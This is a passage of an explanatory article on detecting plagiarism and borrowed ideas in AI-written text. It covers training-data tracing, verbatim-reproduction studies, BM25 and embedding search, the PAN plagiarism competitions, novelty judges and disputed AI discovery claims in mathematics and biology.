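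*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data of the OLMo language models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with the models. The data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). From each position in a model's response, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. This takes only one search per position, because the tool uses a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. The tool looks up where the rest of the response would fall in this list, and the entry just before or just after that place shares the longest opening run of tokens with the rest of the response.

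Most of these runs are ordinary phrases, so the tool filters them. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one or continues past the end of a sentence. For each remaining run, it multiplies the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long runs and runs with rare words get very small products. It keeps the runs with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. It then fetches up to ten documents that contain each run and ranks the documents by their relevance to the whole exchange. The search took about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens.

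In one example from Liu and colleagues, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. They warn against assuming that the matched document caused the output. The model may have learned the phrase from another document or put it together itself. Estimating which documents influenced an output requires other methods, which examine the model rather than the text.

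OLMoTrace also needs the complete training data, which the makers of most leading models keep private. Like fingerprinting, it depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code in which the names of variables and functions had been changed. Results were measured by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of a score given to each search, which is 1 if the first true source is the top result, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Longer snippets contain more of the changed names, which break the matching text into short pieces that many programs share.

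*SoftMatcha 2*, a search system from 2026, can find a phrase in very large collections of text even when some words have been substituted, inserted or deleted. Because it searches for a specific phrase, it suits lightly edited text better than a paragraph rewritten from scratch.

### How much models repeat word for word

A supervisor who runs an exact search on a model's text will usually find little. The largest count comes from news publishers' copyright cases against OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated the publishers' articles verbatim, or 0.00012 per cent. The publishers' own experts found a rate of 0.00011 per cent for the New York Times and the Daily News papers, and less for the others. Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026)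 reports that the longest passages ran to 29 and 43 words. In book authors' parallel cases, MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the company as putting the rate at 0.00007 per cent at most, typically with a few dozen words repeated.

OpenAI has an interest in a low number, and the publishers dispute the sample. In July, The New York Times (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that the company had violated court orders and failed to preserve its chat logs. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for the material, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). OpenAI repeated the count of 24 in a brief on 23 October, and PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the court had not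 ruled on the company's arguments.

Even if the count is right, it doesn't measure the risk of copying in a long essay. A request for a recipe counts as one of the 20 million conversations, although nobody would expect it to produce a newspaper article. The count also covers only works by the parties to the lawsuit, so it would miss a conversation that repeated a page from any other publication.

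*StoryScope* (2026) had five models write stories, which averaged about 4,500 words in the test set, and compared each with a human story paired with the same prompt. The check flagged a pair if the two stories shared a run of 13 words that chance overlap between unrelated stories could not explain. It flagged between 0.43 per cent of pairs (Kimi K2.5) and 1.17 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash), with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at just over 0.6 per cent. A stricter test, which among other things required an identical run of at least 30 tokens, flagged between 0.07 and 0.32 per cent. The clearest cases involved often-reprinted classics, such as *Heart of Darkness* and *The Yellow Wallpaper*. The comparison would have missed a sentence copied from any story other than the paired one.

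*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave models the title and abstract of published research papers and had them write the rest. Some of the originals had appeared in 2019 and were probably in the training data. The papers by OpenAI's models did not reproduce the originals, but they shared some material with them, including titles and one widely reported table of statistics.

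Researchers can compare outputs with a model's full training data only if they use open models. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models ordinary sentences to continue, excluding any that occurred in the training data, and compared up to 256 tokens of each continuation with the full training collection. Everyday sentences led to a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens in 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of outputs, and sentences closer to the subjects of the training data did so in 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. When Barmina and colleagues sampled ten continuations of each sentence, 11 to 16 per cent of the subject-specific sentences produced at least one such match. Much of the repeated text was standard wording, such as the licence notice of an open-access journal, or passages from the Bible. The rates may not apply to commercial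 products, because these were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

The rate depends heavily on how long a match has to be. An earlier study of 2024 models, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), counted strings of at least 50 characters, or eight to ten words, that also appeared in a large copy of the web. These strings made up 8 to 15 per cent of the models' text. Only about 2.5 per cent of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000 characters. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing. Most people who wrote on the same tasks had no overlap, but a few had copied whole film reviews, which raised the human average for reviews above 7 per cent.

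AI models seem to reproduce long passages word for word from memory only rarely in ordinary use, and these passages come mainly from texts that occur many times in the training data. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a little-known essay this way. An exact search will find almost no matches for nearly any text by a current model, even one that closely paraphrases somebody else's work, so a lack of matches is weak evidence of originality. Exact search is still worth running because it takes little effort, and because a model that reads web pages while it writes can also copy from a page that was never in its training data.

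### Keywords and embeddings

*BM25* is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query, whatever order the words come in. Each shared word adds to a document's score, and rare words add more. For a query Q and a document D, the score is

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) ],

where the sum runs over the words q in the query, f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length, and L is the average length in the collection. The constants k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75.

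The weight IDF(q) measures how rare the word q is. If n of the N documents in the collection contain the word, then IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]. In a collection of 100,000 papers, a word that occurs in half of them gets a weight of 0.69, and a word that occurs in only ten gets 9.16, about thirteen times as much. The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, a word that occurs ten times counts only about twice as much as a word that occurs once.

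BM25 can still find reworded text if the paraphrase keeps the rare words. A paraphrase of a physicist's paper has to keep the names of materials, instruments and effects, because they have no synonyms. An essay about a novel has fewer such words, and the characters' names don't help much because other essays on the novel contain them too.

An embedding search doesn't need shared words. It treats the embeddings of two passages as vectors, u and v, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them,

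cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and lower for unrelated passages. "The narrator gives two dates for the same funeral" and "He can't decide when they buried his father" would score fairly high although they have no word in common. But two critics' independent remarks about the funeral would also score fairly high, because the cosine reflects similarity of content, whether or not anyone copied.

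Since the two methods make different mistakes, many systems use both. One way to combine them is *reciprocal rank fusion*, which ignores the scores and adds up each document's 1/(c + rank) from both lists, where c is a constant, often 60. A document that comes first by BM25 and tenth by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A document that comes third in both gets 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher.

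The program can search for sources using the whole text as one query or each sentence as a separate query. If a text draws on four papers, a single query mixes the vocabulary of all four, and the results may favour documents that resemble the mixture. A single sentence is more likely to come from one source. After searching for each sentence, the program adds up each document's scores, so documents that appear repeatedly rank high.

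### Marking the copied paragraphs

The best public tests of these methods come from PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions that ran plagiarism tasks from 2009 to 2015 and again in 2025. For the 2025 task, the organisers paired scientific papers on similar subjects from the preprint server arXiv (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*). In most pairs, they replaced between a fifth and all of one paper's paragraphs with paragraphs from the other that a language model had paraphrased. A detection program received both papers and had to mark the copied passages and match them with their originals.

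*Recall* is the share of the copied text that a program marked, and *precision* is the share of the marked text that was really copied. The organisers also ran the programs on a dataset from PAN's earlier years:

| Method | Recall, 2025 set | Precision, 2025 set | Recall, older set | Precision, older set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences (PAN's 2012 baseline) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
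| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Team from Foshan University | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Team chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Team jrluo | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The 2012 baseline, which looks for overlapping word sequences much as in the funeral example, missed 92 per cent of the machine-paraphrased text. Linq, an embedding model made for search, found 82 per cent of it. For each paragraph in the suspicious paper, the Linq method took the closest paragraph in the other paper and flagged the pair if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. The organisers added Linq after the teams had submitted their programs, and it found more of the copied text than any of those programs did. However, more than 40 per cent of the text it flagged had not been plagiarised.

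To test for false alarms, the organisers had a language model paraphrase some of a paper's own paragraphs, as an honest author might do to polish the English. The Qwen2 method and another based on Llama embeddings flagged these paraphrases more often than copied paragraphs, about twice as often in Llama's case. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest that the paired papers were so close in subject that these embeddings could not distinguish a copied paragraph from one merely on the same topic. The teams' own programs flagged copied paragraphs more often than the honest paraphrases.

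Most of the newer methods did much worse on the older dataset. Qwen2 found almost as much of the copied text as before, but it also marked a lot of text that wasn't copied. This is partly because the older competitions planted copied sentences or even parts of sentences, while the embedding baselines compared whole paragraphs. The 2012 baseline was right about 99 per cent of what it marked. A supervisor can't assume that a threshold set on one kind of text will work on another, and a book review may differ from an arXiv paper more than these two datasets differ from each other.

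### Finding the sources among 100,000 papers

In the 2025 competition, the programs were given the source and only had to find the copied parts. A supervisor normally starts with only the suspicious text. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which tested this harder task. The organisers used four open language models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to write new papers, each based on two to four real ones. The programs had to find the real ones in a collection of 100,000 papers.

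The main test set contained 200 of these texts, which the organisers selected from 1,000 attempts, 898 of which gave usable papers. They removed the shortest papers, had two language models score the rest for how well they preserved searchable traces of their sources, and had a third model pick 50 texts from each of the four writers. The selection favoured texts whose sources a search could find, but not too easily, so the results describe copies already judged traceable.

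| Method | R@10 | R@100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP, BM25 and embeddings for each sentence | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| Team ENGsTF, BM25 and embeddings for longer chunks, reranked | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.908 |
| BM25 with the whole text as the query | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.832 |
| Linq embeddings of the whole text | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.699 |
| Matching numbers only | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.321 |

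On average, the winning program's first ten results included 85 per cent of a text's sources, and its first hundred included 96 per cent. Its first result was nearly always a true source. The program searched for one sentence at a time, which worked better in the team's tests than searching for up to ten sentences or the full document. The team also tuned the program's settings on 200 practice texts it had built from the collection, which the organisers consider an important reason for its lead.

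BM25 beat Linq's embeddings this time, although Linq had been far ahead of the 2012 word-sequence baseline in 2025. These results are compatible because the baseline needs several matching words in a row, which paraphrasing usually breaks up, while BM25 matches individual words in any order. A whole scientific paper contains enough technical terms to identify its sources even after heavy rewording. The organisers point to the large share of physics and computer science papers on arXiv. BM25's advantage may well disappear in subjects with a less specialized vocabulary.

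Most programs found one source and missed the others. The organisers' procedure merged the papers in stages, so the last paper added left the clearest traces. For a text with three sources, a program typically listed the last one near the top and missed the two earlier ones. Only the winning program regularly found those as well. Finding one source can be enough for a supervisor to show that a text is not what it is presented as, but the text may have other sources that the program missed.

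### A less controlled test

The organisers doubted that a real plagiarist would take such care to keep the sources traceable, so they also made a simpler set. They gave one model, GPT-OSS 120B, three papers in a single prompt and asked for a new paper. They removed faulty outputs but did not select for quality, which left 543 texts. The first published results for this set were wrong because it contained invalid texts. Ziqian Zhang pointed this out, and the organisers have corrected the results.

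In the corrected results, the best R@10 was 0.797, from a team that did not explain its method. BM25 reached 0.775 when run on separate paragraphs and 0.550 when run on the whole text. A program that combined BM25 with embeddings reached 0.774 and put 92.5 per cent of the sources among its first hundred results. JLP, which won the main test, had not submitted its code, so nobody knows how it would have done.

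Several programs found more sources here than in the filtered set. The paragraph-based program's score rose from 0.630 to 0.775, but its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.935 to 0.774, so its first result was more often not a source. The set seems to contain many texts that are easy to trace and a sizeable group on which every program failed. GPT-OSS wrote only a quarter of the filtered texts, and those were among the easier ones to trace, so the model may also explain some of the improvement.

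The failures are hard to interpret. With no controls on what it wrote, the model could ignore a source or make things up. Greiner-Petter and colleagues question whether some of the texts still contain enough traceable material to count as plagiarism, so they did not use the set for the official ranking. Even the filtered set contained one such text. It discussed digital health tools and mental well-being, but one of its source papers was about turning stories into videos and another was about a type of image-recognition model. Every program scored zero on it. A search that finds nothing in a text like that is scored as a failure, even though there was no copy to find. The true detection rate could therefore be higher than these figures suggest, but measuring the difference would require deciding which texts are really copies.

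### How many flagged texts are copies

Both competitions put every source where the programs could find it, but a supervisor's search may not reach the source. It may be behind a paywall, in a printed book, in another language or in a private manuscript, and a search of a collection that lacks the source will still return the closest documents it has. The tests also used only scientific papers from arXiv, and all of them planted the text to be found. When a writer takes only a research idea and develops it in new text, these methods may have nothing to match, and text detectors have done badly on copied research ideas.

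The 2026 test also left out original texts. Every query was a generated text that the organisers treated as a copy, so the test could not measure false alarms. Because a program always ranks the whole collection, it will return ten papers on the same subject even when a supervisor checks an entirely original paper. To use the program to flag suspicious texts, somebody has to decide how high the top score must be. The competition did not test that decision, and the results on PAN's older data show that a threshold can fail badly when the texts change.

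False alarms matter most when copying is rare. In an invented example, a supervisor checks 1,000 texts, of which 20 are copied. The program detects 90 per cent of the copies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the original texts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged texts are copies, or 27 per cent. In general, if c is the share of texts that are copied, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

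share of flagged texts that are copied = d·c / [d·c + f·(1 − c)].

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the share of flagged texts that were copied would rise to 65 per cent. With the original program, it would be 95 per cent if half of the 1,000 texts were copied. So a precision figure from a test is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of copies in that test. In the PAN 2025 data, 69 per cent of the pairs contained copied text. Linq's precision of 0.58 was measured on that mixture, and it would be far lower in a collection where only one text in fifty was copied.

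A program like the one in the illustration is still useful if supervisors treat a flag only as a reason to investigate. Treating all 67 flags as proof would catch 18 copies but also accuse 49 honest writers. Each flag comes with a candidate source, so a person can read the two texts side by side. Close paraphrases will usually be obvious, and at ten minutes a pair, the checks take about eleven hours.

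Side-by-side reading can clear the 49, but it can't find copies that the search missed. If the sources of ten of the 20 copied texts are not in the collection, the program should trace nine of the other ten. Most of the remaining eleven will be among the texts that passed.

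## Judging whether the ideas are borrowed

A writer can take the argument of a critical essay, support it with other passages from the same novel and write every sentence in new words. A text search may then rank the essay no higher than dozens of others about the same book. The new text still adds very little, because the insight that makes it worth reading came from the essay. To show this, a supervisor has to find the essay and compare the ideas in the two texts.

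### Comparing two arguments part by part

The comparison starts by reducing the text to its problem, its method and its claim, in words plain enough that the writer's terminology doesn't get in the way. The supervisor then searches for earlier work on each part separately, since a source may have used the same method on a different subject. Finally, the supervisor matches the parts of the closest earlier text with those of the new one and notes what is left over. In the example of the novel, the result might look like this:

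| Part | Earlier essay | AI's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Is the narrator honest about his father? | Can readers trust the narrator's memories? |
| Method | Compare the two dates he gives for the funeral | Compare the dates he gives for the funeral and for the sale of the house |
| Claim | He missed the funeral and is hiding it | He was absent when his father was buried and conceals it |

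Only the sale of the house is left over, and it is one more example of the same discrepancy.

Whether two texts seem to share ideas depends on how much detail the supervisor compares. Any two essays about an unreliable narrator match if described broadly enough, while a detailed comparison will show some difference even between a close copy and its source. Addressing the same problem is weak evidence of borrowing, because many critics work on the same one. Following the same series of steps in the argument is much stronger evidence if the writer could easily have chosen others.

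### Thirteen experts and fifty research documents

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to presume that 50 AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system, and four were proposals that Chenglei Si and colleagues had published as examples from their idea-generating system. Gupta and Pruthi produced the other 36 with Si's system, running on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For these 36, the researchers named topics they knew well and chose three of five proposals on each topic.

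The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. When a score was 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the score if the authors disagreed.

| Final score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, checked by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches that of one or two earlier papers one to one | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A significant part of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
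| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 per cent. Counting the six cases in which nobody could reach the source authors, the share is 36 per cent. None of the documents acknowledged the sources.

The last column also shows how often the experts overstated the copying. Source authors responded about 18 documents and rejected the accusation for 6 of them, which ended with a score below 4. If they had rejected a third of the unanswered accusations too, the total would be 32 per cent. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling people to presume copying may bias them towards finding it, and they report four cases in which source authors lowered a score by two points or more. Source authors may also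 be biased towards finding copying, since people readily recognize their own work in other people's. But the experts name a source for each accusation, so anyone can compare the two documents.

The 24 per cent is still a rough figure. The experts had limited time and probably missed some sources, in which case the true share is higher. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone puts the range at about 14 to 37 per cent. The study included no proposals written by people. Experts given the same instructions might well have found borrowed methods in those too, so the result doesn't show that AI systems borrow more than human researchers do.

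One of Si's published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", received a score of 5. It proposes a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answers. Gupta and Pruthi matched each component of its method with a section of a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. For example, the proposal uses "resonance graph" for what Lin's paper calls a "weighted adjacency matrix". An adjacency matrix is a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected, and a graph shows the same connections as points and lines, so the new name doesn't add a new idea. Lin's team confirmed the match.

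### Why novelty ratings miss copied ideas

Si and colleagues had earlier asked experts to rate proposals for novelty without mentioning copying, and the experts rated the AI's proposals more novel than people's. But two of the four examples the team published received a 4 and a 5 in the later study, and the source authors confirmed both scores.

A person rating novelty compares a proposal with what they remember. If they haven't read the source, or don't recognize it under new terminology, the proposal seems new and they give it a high score. Someone who presumes copying has a reason to look for a source. If they find one, others can check it. If they don't, they have learned less, because the source may be outside the literature they know.

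This explanation is plausible, but Gupta and Pruthi did not test it directly. They gave all their experts the same instruction, so their results could also differ from Si's because of the choice of experts or the time the experts spent. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same proposals to two randomly chosen groups, asking one to rate novelty and the other to find a source.

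*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) suggests that more elaborate systems avoid borrowing ideas. Six experts each rated five research plans, each from a different kind of system, on a scale from 0 to 5. Novelty averaged 4.17 for plans from systems modelled on Google's Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents debate an idea, and for plans from a system that loads many abstracts into Gemini 3 Pro and looks for gaps. Plans from a simpler system that only criticizes and revises its own drafts averaged 2.17.

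Each average comes from six ratings, and in four of the five research fields the scores appear to come from a single expert. More importantly, Saraogi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search for sources or run any similarity check, yet they take the high scores as evidence that multi-step systems copy less. That doesn't follow, because raters would also have given a high score to a reworked idea from a paper they hadn't read. The newer systems may copy less than the one Gupta and Pruthi tested, but finding out would require searching for the sources.

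### Detectors and the missing source

The system that produced the 36 new proposals already had a plagiarism filter. It searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for up to 100 related papers and kept the ten most similar. Claude then compared each one with the proposal. The filter discarded only about 1 per cent of proposals, and the documents that scored 5 had passed checks of this kind.

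To measure such filters, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Two models then tried to recognize the copies under three conditions:

| What the model had | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The copy and a Semantic Scholar search | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The copy alone | 32.7% | 1.3% |

Both models usually recognized a copy when they had the source, so they did worse with the search mostly because they didn't find it. OpenScholar, a search system that uses embeddings of 45 million papers, and the commercial service Turnitin each checked 36 of the copies and detected none. On the 12 confirmed cases from the expert study, OpenScholar listed the true source for one and Turnitin for none.

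These models date from 2024, and the best programs in the 2026 plagiarism competition found sources far more often. But those programs searched with whole papers, most of which were selected because their sources could be traced, and a short proposal has less text to match. Every text in Gupta and Pruthi's test was a copy, so a supervisor can't use the figures to estimate how often original work would be falsely accused.

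### OpenNovelty

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, automate the whole comparison. Their system, built to help peer reviewers, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works as follows:

1. The model reads the paper and writes down its core task in 5 to 15 words, using general terms instead of the names the paper invents. It also extracts one to three claimed contributions.
2. It writes a search query for the task and one for each contribution, then rewords each query twice. The searches cover academic papers, and the system removes anything published after the paper in question. In one example, 2,328 results shrank to 73 papers.
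3. The model compares the full text of the paper with each of the closest candidates separately. For each contribution it decides that the candidate can refute the claim to novelty, that it cannot, or that the relation is unclear.
4. If it decides that a candidate can refute a claim, it must quote the matching passages from both papers. A program looks for the quotations in the two texts, allowing for small differences. If it can't find them, the system changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

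The first step should help catch renamed ideas, since a good summary of the "resonance" proposal would describe a way to measure a model's uncertainty. The last step prevents the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still quote two real passages and wrongly conclude that they express the same idea.

Zhang and colleagues decided that false accusations do more harm than missed sources, so they accept missing more sources to make fewer false accusations. That suits peer review, where a false accusation hurts an author. A supervisor training a writer might prefer to catch more sources, even with more false accusations. The system also can't analyse figures or reliably read formulas, and its search engine misses some papers, notably those in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues warn that "cannot refute" means only that the search found no conflicting work.

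OpenNovelty reports running its system on more than 500 conference submissions but gives no accuracy figure. It describes the analysis as preliminary and lists a comparison with expert judgements as future work. A supervisor can use the system to find papers worth reading, but nobody has published how often its verdicts are right.

### How stable AI judges of novelty are

Researchers have tested other automated judges, with discouraging results. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected research ideas whose originality peer reviewers had clearly praised or disputed. They added ideas generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they assumed to be less novel. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 of the generated ideas with human ones, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human idea every time.

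Six language models then had to pick the more novel idea in each pair. In one version of the instructions, Sternlicht and colleagues told the models that reviewers had found one of the ideas novel and the other not. When the researchers left out that sentence and only asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points on pairs with a generated idea, and it changed its verdict on 55.8 per cent of those pairs. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, whether or not the reviewers and the professor judged the ideas correctly.

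Access to earlier papers helped less than one might expect. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had first agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. After reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing parts, overlooking that nobody had combined them before. Two specialized novelty checkers (OpenNovelty was not one of them), which search the literature before deciding, did worse than the same model asked a single plain question.

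Even a program that accurately predicts reviewers' opinions of novelty may be recognizing good papers rather than novel ones. According to *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), reviewers' novelty scores are in practice inseparable from how well the authors carried out the work. When reviewers agreed that a paper had little novelty, the conference almost always rejected it. The collection Sternlicht's team built also makes novelty hard to separate from quality, since its novel papers had top ratings and the others had very low ones.

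Two capable judges can also disagree about the same ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched for earlier versions of 415 proposed experiments. Claude called 28 of them close variants of existing work, while GPT called 115 close variants and 2 equivalent. Their agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27. A judge that cites real papers may still be too generous. *PRISM* (2026) found that SEA, an automated reviewer, was slightly better than human reviewers at supporting its comments on novelty with evidence, but 83 per cent of those comments endorsed the novelty of the paper under review, compared with 62 per cent of the human reviewers' comments.

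### Value over a language model

In *Value Over Language Model*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) assess originality by measuring how much a text contains beyond what a language model would write from the task description alone. For a news article, the description is the headline. Their method doesn't involve searching the literature.

The procedure extracts K separate facts from the article and has the model write a new article from the headline and those facts. It then measures how improbable the new article would be to a model that had seen only the headline. An article written from the headline alone goes through the same steps as a baseline. If the first article is significantly less probable than the baseline, the procedure removes some facts and tries again, until the difference disappears with i facts left. The score is

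V = 1 − i / K.

If an article has 20 facts and the difference disappears when 6 remain, V is 0.7. In the test, the median V was 0.7 for articles by journalists and 0 for articles the model had written from headlines. Rewording an article or translating it into another language and back had little effect on how improbable its content was.

The method can identify generic text, but it doesn't show a supervisor whether an AI writer borrowed its ideas. If the writer reworked the little-known essay about the novel, the copy would score high, because a model given only the assignment would be unlikely to come up with the essay's argument. A high score shows that the material didn't come from the model's default answer, but it could have come from an uncredited source.

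The score also depends on the model. Sharma and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and text written by a different model received some credit even when no human had contributed. Scores from two ways of choosing which facts to remove were only weakly correlated (rank correlation of about 0.27). The researchers advise against using the score to assess or penalize anyone.

### Solving a problem and finding its solution

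The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems across many publications. Thomas Bloom's online index listed 685 of them as open at the end of October 2025. That month, claims spread that GPT-5 had solved several problems the index listed as open, but the solutions had already been published.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke give a more modest account in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list ten problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions that the index had missed, and ten more for which it found notable partial progress. They explain that solutions are often as scattered as the problems, so it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is still open or was solved decades ago and forgotten by most mathematicians.

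GPT-5 was useful as a search tool, and presenting a result with the paper it came from is not copying. The error was describing the search as a solution. A supervisor would avoid this error by asking whether the AI had produced an argument itself or only found a paper that contained one.

Other cases are harder to classify. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. The register separates work that built on known literature from work for which comparable literature was found only afterwards, and entries can move between categories when earlier work turns up. The survey also cites a study that classed 13 of the problems as addressed by AI. The AI had found existing solutions to eight of them, and its solutions to the other five seemed new.

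When an earlier version of a solution is found only after the solution was written, the solution looks like a *rediscovery*, meaning that the writer reached the same result without depending on the earlier work. This is difficult to establish for an AI writer, because the earlier paper may have been in its training data and it may have drawn on that paper without being able to report it. A human mathematician can at least say what they have read, though they may have forgotten some of it.

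### Why a correct proof may not be new

A computer can check each step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, the theorem holds. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem.

The proof checker examines only the statement and the proof, so it accepts a proof copied from a 1970 journal as readily as an original one. Whether a proof is new depends on everything published before it. A single earlier proof would show that it isn't new, but a search that finds none can only make newness more likely.

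*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a proof that an AI system called Aristotle wrote in Lean. After the proof was accepted, a forum participant, KoishiChan, searched for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to other problems supposedly solved by AI. The writeup calls the problem the first from Bloom's collection that an AI solved autonomously with no known earlier solution, but adds that one may still exist.

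A small calculation shows how much a failed search is worth. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a result is new, and r the probability that the search finds an earlier solution if there is one. After an unsuccessful search,

probability that the result is new = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

If p is 40 per cent and the searcher finds four out of five existing solutions, a failed search raises the probability that no earlier solution exists to 77 per cent. If the searcher finds 19 out of 20, it rises to 93 per cent. KoishiChan's record therefore matters, and a supervisor should ask how good a search was before relying on its failure to find anything. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted mathematics, treats its 50 examples as claims to have resolved open problems, since some may turn out to overlap with earlier work.

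### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the search. The company's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

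Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that his group had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group had recognized the repeating pattern more than a year before the announcement. The group had not published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude in its work for three years, and Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other records from Mestre that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

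Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that the company claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside the enzyme and acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

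The two findings match closely when compared part by part. According to Mestre, the enzymes and the repeating pattern are the same, and both groups supported their findings with data from the same 2022 experiment. His group was first if his records are accurate. Neither the match nor the timing shows whether Claude's result depended on his work.

If it did, and the announcement presented the result as Claude's own, this was copying, even if nobody at Anthropic knew. Otherwise, Claude rediscovered something that a few specialists already knew. *Failure to credit* is a separate fault, which means leaving out earlier work that one has used or knows about. Someone who rediscovers a result commits it by continuing to claim priority after learning of the earlier work. Anthropic could hardly have cited an unpublished manuscript it had not seen, and a literature search would not have found one. But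 a company Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 that covered the enzymes. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so a search that included patents might have found the enzymes, though perhaps not the repeating pattern.

Similarities can be evidence of copying, but their strength depends on how likely they would be without it:

odds of copying after seeing the match = odds before × P(match if copied) / P(match if independent).

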